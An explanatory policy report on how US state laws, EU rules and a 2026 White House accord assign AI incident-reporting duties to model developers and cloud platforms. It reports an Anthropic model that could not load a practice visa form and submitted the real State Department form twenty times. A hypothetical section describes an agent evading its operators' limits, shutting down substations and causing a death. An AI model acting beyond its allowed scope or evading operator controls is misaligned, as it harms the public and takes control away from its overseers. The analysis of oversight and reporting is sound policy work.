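The threshold of 10^26 operations creates another gap. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took less computing power than that. If so, an incident involving one of them might not be reportable in either state, however capable the model was. Kaplan did not name the models, and his count may differ from the states', which require a developer that improves an older model to include the computing power that went into the original. The European threshold is ten times lower, and the Commission can also designate a model below it.

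### Whether a cloud platform has duties of its own

Under California's SB 53, renting out the chips for a training run does not make a compute provider a frontier developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may be frontier developers because of their own models, but the law requires a developer to report only incidents involving its own models. If Amazon found that Claude had caused a death, Anthropic, not Amazon, would have to report it to the state.

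SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to check customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model. Operators would also have needed a way to shut down those customers' work promptly. Lawmakers left these duties out of SB 53.

A platform may still report incidents voluntarily, because California's emergency office must also accept reports from the public. But SB 53 does not require developers to tell the companies that host their models about the incidents they report, and it exempts those reports from the state's public records law. AWS could therefore be running an Anthropic model without knowing that Anthropic had reported an incident involving it to the state.

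SB 53 also lets the attorney general penalize a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework, which turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. OpenAI designates its Frontier Governance Framework as the one California requires and also uses it as the public summary of its safety framework under the European code. If OpenAI promised in that document to inspect its compute providers' buildings once a year, California could fine it for missing an inspection. The threat of a fine makes such a promise more valuable but also gives OpenAI's lawyers a reason to keep promises about partners vague.

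Other states may go further. CIO Dive reported in the spring that an Illinois bill awaiting the governor's signature would add outside audits of model safety.

### What the Accord's signatories promised

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. First, a company monitors what its models can do and how they behave in training and in use, and makes sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator makes a separate assessment. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and ensures the company fixes any problems.

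The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By December 31, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The promise about the board committee is weaker. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the same day.

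A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish, as Stan pointed out. Faisal (2026) added in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the task force has not defined the "critical areas" that the new controls are supposed to monitor.

Nvidia and SpaceX are the only signatories known in this supply chain mainly as suppliers of chips or computing power, but the accord applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. Nvidia's promises therefore seem to cover its own models, and SpaceX's seem to cover Grok. The published accounts describe no requirement for Nvidia to check who buys its chips, or for SpaceX to check what Anthropic runs at Colossus 1.

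"Deploy" could also include running another developer's model for customers. Google's controls and audits would then have to cover Claude on Google's cloud. Amazon and Microsoft would have no such duty under either reading, because they did not sign.

Faisal also reported that the task force will now communicate with the signatories through the Frontier Model Forum. Nvidia and SpaceX were not members in June, so unless they have joined since, the two suppliers will depend on a group run by other companies.

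### Is the Accord more binding than a contract?

The White House Accord is weaker in court than a contract. It creates no new regulatory requirements and has no clear penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". SpaceX can sue for its losses if Anthropic breaks their computing contract, but a cloud customer harmed because a signatory never hired an auditor could not sue under the accord.

A signatory may still face legal consequences for what it says about the accord. Anthropic and SpaceX now have public shareholders, who could sue if either company misled them about its compliance. If a large developer copies the accord's promises into its California framework, the state can penalize it for breaking them.

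The government also has informal power that an ordinary contract partner lacks, as the recall of Fable 5 showed. A company that sells to federal agencies or needs export licenses may take a presidential request more seriously than a contract term it could break with little consequence. But the accord depends on the administration's continued attention, unlike a contract, which stays in force even if the other side loses interest.

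### The White House demand for incident reports

The administration tested that informal power within two weeks of the signing. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The model sent 20 incomplete applications, one in May and the rest in August. The department processed none of them and found no intrusion into its systems.

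Anthropic notified the department on October 8. The next day, the task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm, as first reported by Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalties or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, described the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over these companies.

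The demand is broader than the state laws. For example, twenty unwanted visa applications injured nobody and would almost certainly not count as a critical safety incident in California. But the demand concerns incidents with a company's own models, so it does not clearly apply to a platform that hosts someone else's models.

The reporting system also did not exist yet. At its first meeting, on October 15, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing it. The system would give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance for companies on preparing for and responding to incidents. The government's 120-day period for settling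 its approach ends on February 12, 2027.

### One incident under all the rules

Suppose that in early 2027 a software company sells power companies an agent that disconnects overloaded equipment. The agent uses a model on a cloud platform similar to Bedrock, where the model's developer cannot see the prompts. Training the model took more than 10^26 operations. Its developer has more than $500 million in revenue and has signed both the European code and the accord.

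The agent gets around its operators' limits and shuts down substations. It does lasting damage to a regional grid in Germany, and a patient in California dies when a hospital loses power. On Monday, March 1, the platform's staff find the agent's instructions in the stored traffic and realize that the model caused both failures. Their lawyers spend a week deciding what to do, and the platform calls the developer at noon on Monday, March 8. The developer confirms the model's role that afternoon.

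| Who must report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | Nobody, under the AI laws | No deadline |
| Developer | A suitable authority in California, if people are still in imminent danger | March 9 |
| Developer | EU AI Office | March 10 |
| Developer | New York's new office, if the model is also in use there | March 11 |
| Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | March 23 |
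| Developer | White House task force | "Immediately", but with no known penalty |

The European deadline is two days because of the damage to the grid. The software company has no duty to report under these AI laws, though its contracts may require it to.

The German power company would have to report earlier, under the EU's general cybersecurity law, NIS2. A company that suffers a significant incident has 24 hours to send its national authority an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. But the company may not know that an AI model was responsible. NIS2 also covers cloud providers, but mainly for incidents that affect their own services, and in this example the platform's servers worked normally.

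None of the AI laws penalizes the platform for the week's delay. If the platform never told the developer, the developer might first learn of the model's role from a journalist, and none of its deadlines would start until then. The developer must report the incident, but only the platform, which has no duty to report, has the prompts. If the platform shares only metadata, the developer may be unable to establish that the model escaped its operators' control. New York's "good reason to believe" standard helps a little, because under it the developer cannot wait for complete proof.

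On a platform like Foundry, where the developer reviews flagged content, the developer might have found the problem itself, and the deadlines could have started a week earlier.

If the same accident happened in Germany in early 2028, the agent would probably count as a high-risk system. The power company would then have to inform the software company immediately, and the software company would have to report to a German authority within two days. The software company's written agreement with the platform could require the platform to hand over the logs. In California, the platform could still say nothing unless its contract with the developer required a call. A clause giving it 24 hours to call would have moved the call from March 8 to March 2.
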